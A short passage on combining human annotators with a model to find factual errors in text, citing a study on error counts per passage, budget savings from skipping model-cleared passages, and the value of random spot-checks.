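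People and models can be more useful together if they make different mistakes. A model that gets the Apollo 11 crew right could flag the sentence about Collins that A and B both passed, and a person could then check it. Almaghout and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators who started from a model's marks recorded 1.6 errors per passage, compared with 0.5 without them. Skipping passages in which the model found no errors cut the budget by 24%. Some of the extra marks may be false marks that people accepted, as happened with the planted marks in the re-annotation study. Any errors in the skipped passages also go unseen, so skipping is safest when people still check a random sample of them.
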